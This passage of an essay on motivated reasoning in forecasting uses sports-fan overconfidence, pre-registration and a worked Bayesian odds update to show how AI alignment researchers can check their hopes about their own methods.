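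Nobody is neutral about human survival, but a researcher can ask people with no stake in her method, preferably non-specialists, to estimate its chances. Pacific Standard's *Hope, the Quintessential Sports Fan Emotion* reports that sports journalists, as well as fans, overestimated football teams. Together, the fans expected their teams to win more than 300 games, although the league played only 256 that season. Researchers could add up their own estimates in the same way. If five laboratories each give their own method a 40% chance of being the first to solve alignment, the total is 200%, so at least some of them must be too hopeful, though the total doesn't show which ones.

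A researcher who names in advance what would change her mind addresses the problem Bar-Hillel and Budescu identified, that desire can influence what evidence people think of. None of the experiments described here tested this safeguard on forecasters, but the psychologists used it themselves. Engelmann and colleagues registered their hypotheses before each experiment, and Simmons and Massey decided who would count as a true believer before they analyzed the predictions. This safeguard also suits a researcher who hopes to find out whether a method works, which is the kind of hope that best fits Nancy Snow's idea of hope as an intellectual virtue.

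Suppose the researcher is about to run a pilot study of her alignment method. She writes down that the pilot is half as likely to fail if alignment is tractable as if it isn't. If it fails, her odds that alignment is tractable should fall from 1:19 to 1:38, a chance of 2.6%, and she should move to the hospital tool. She'll be tempted to say instead that the pilot was badly designed. She may be right, but she'll have to explain why she didn't think so the week before.
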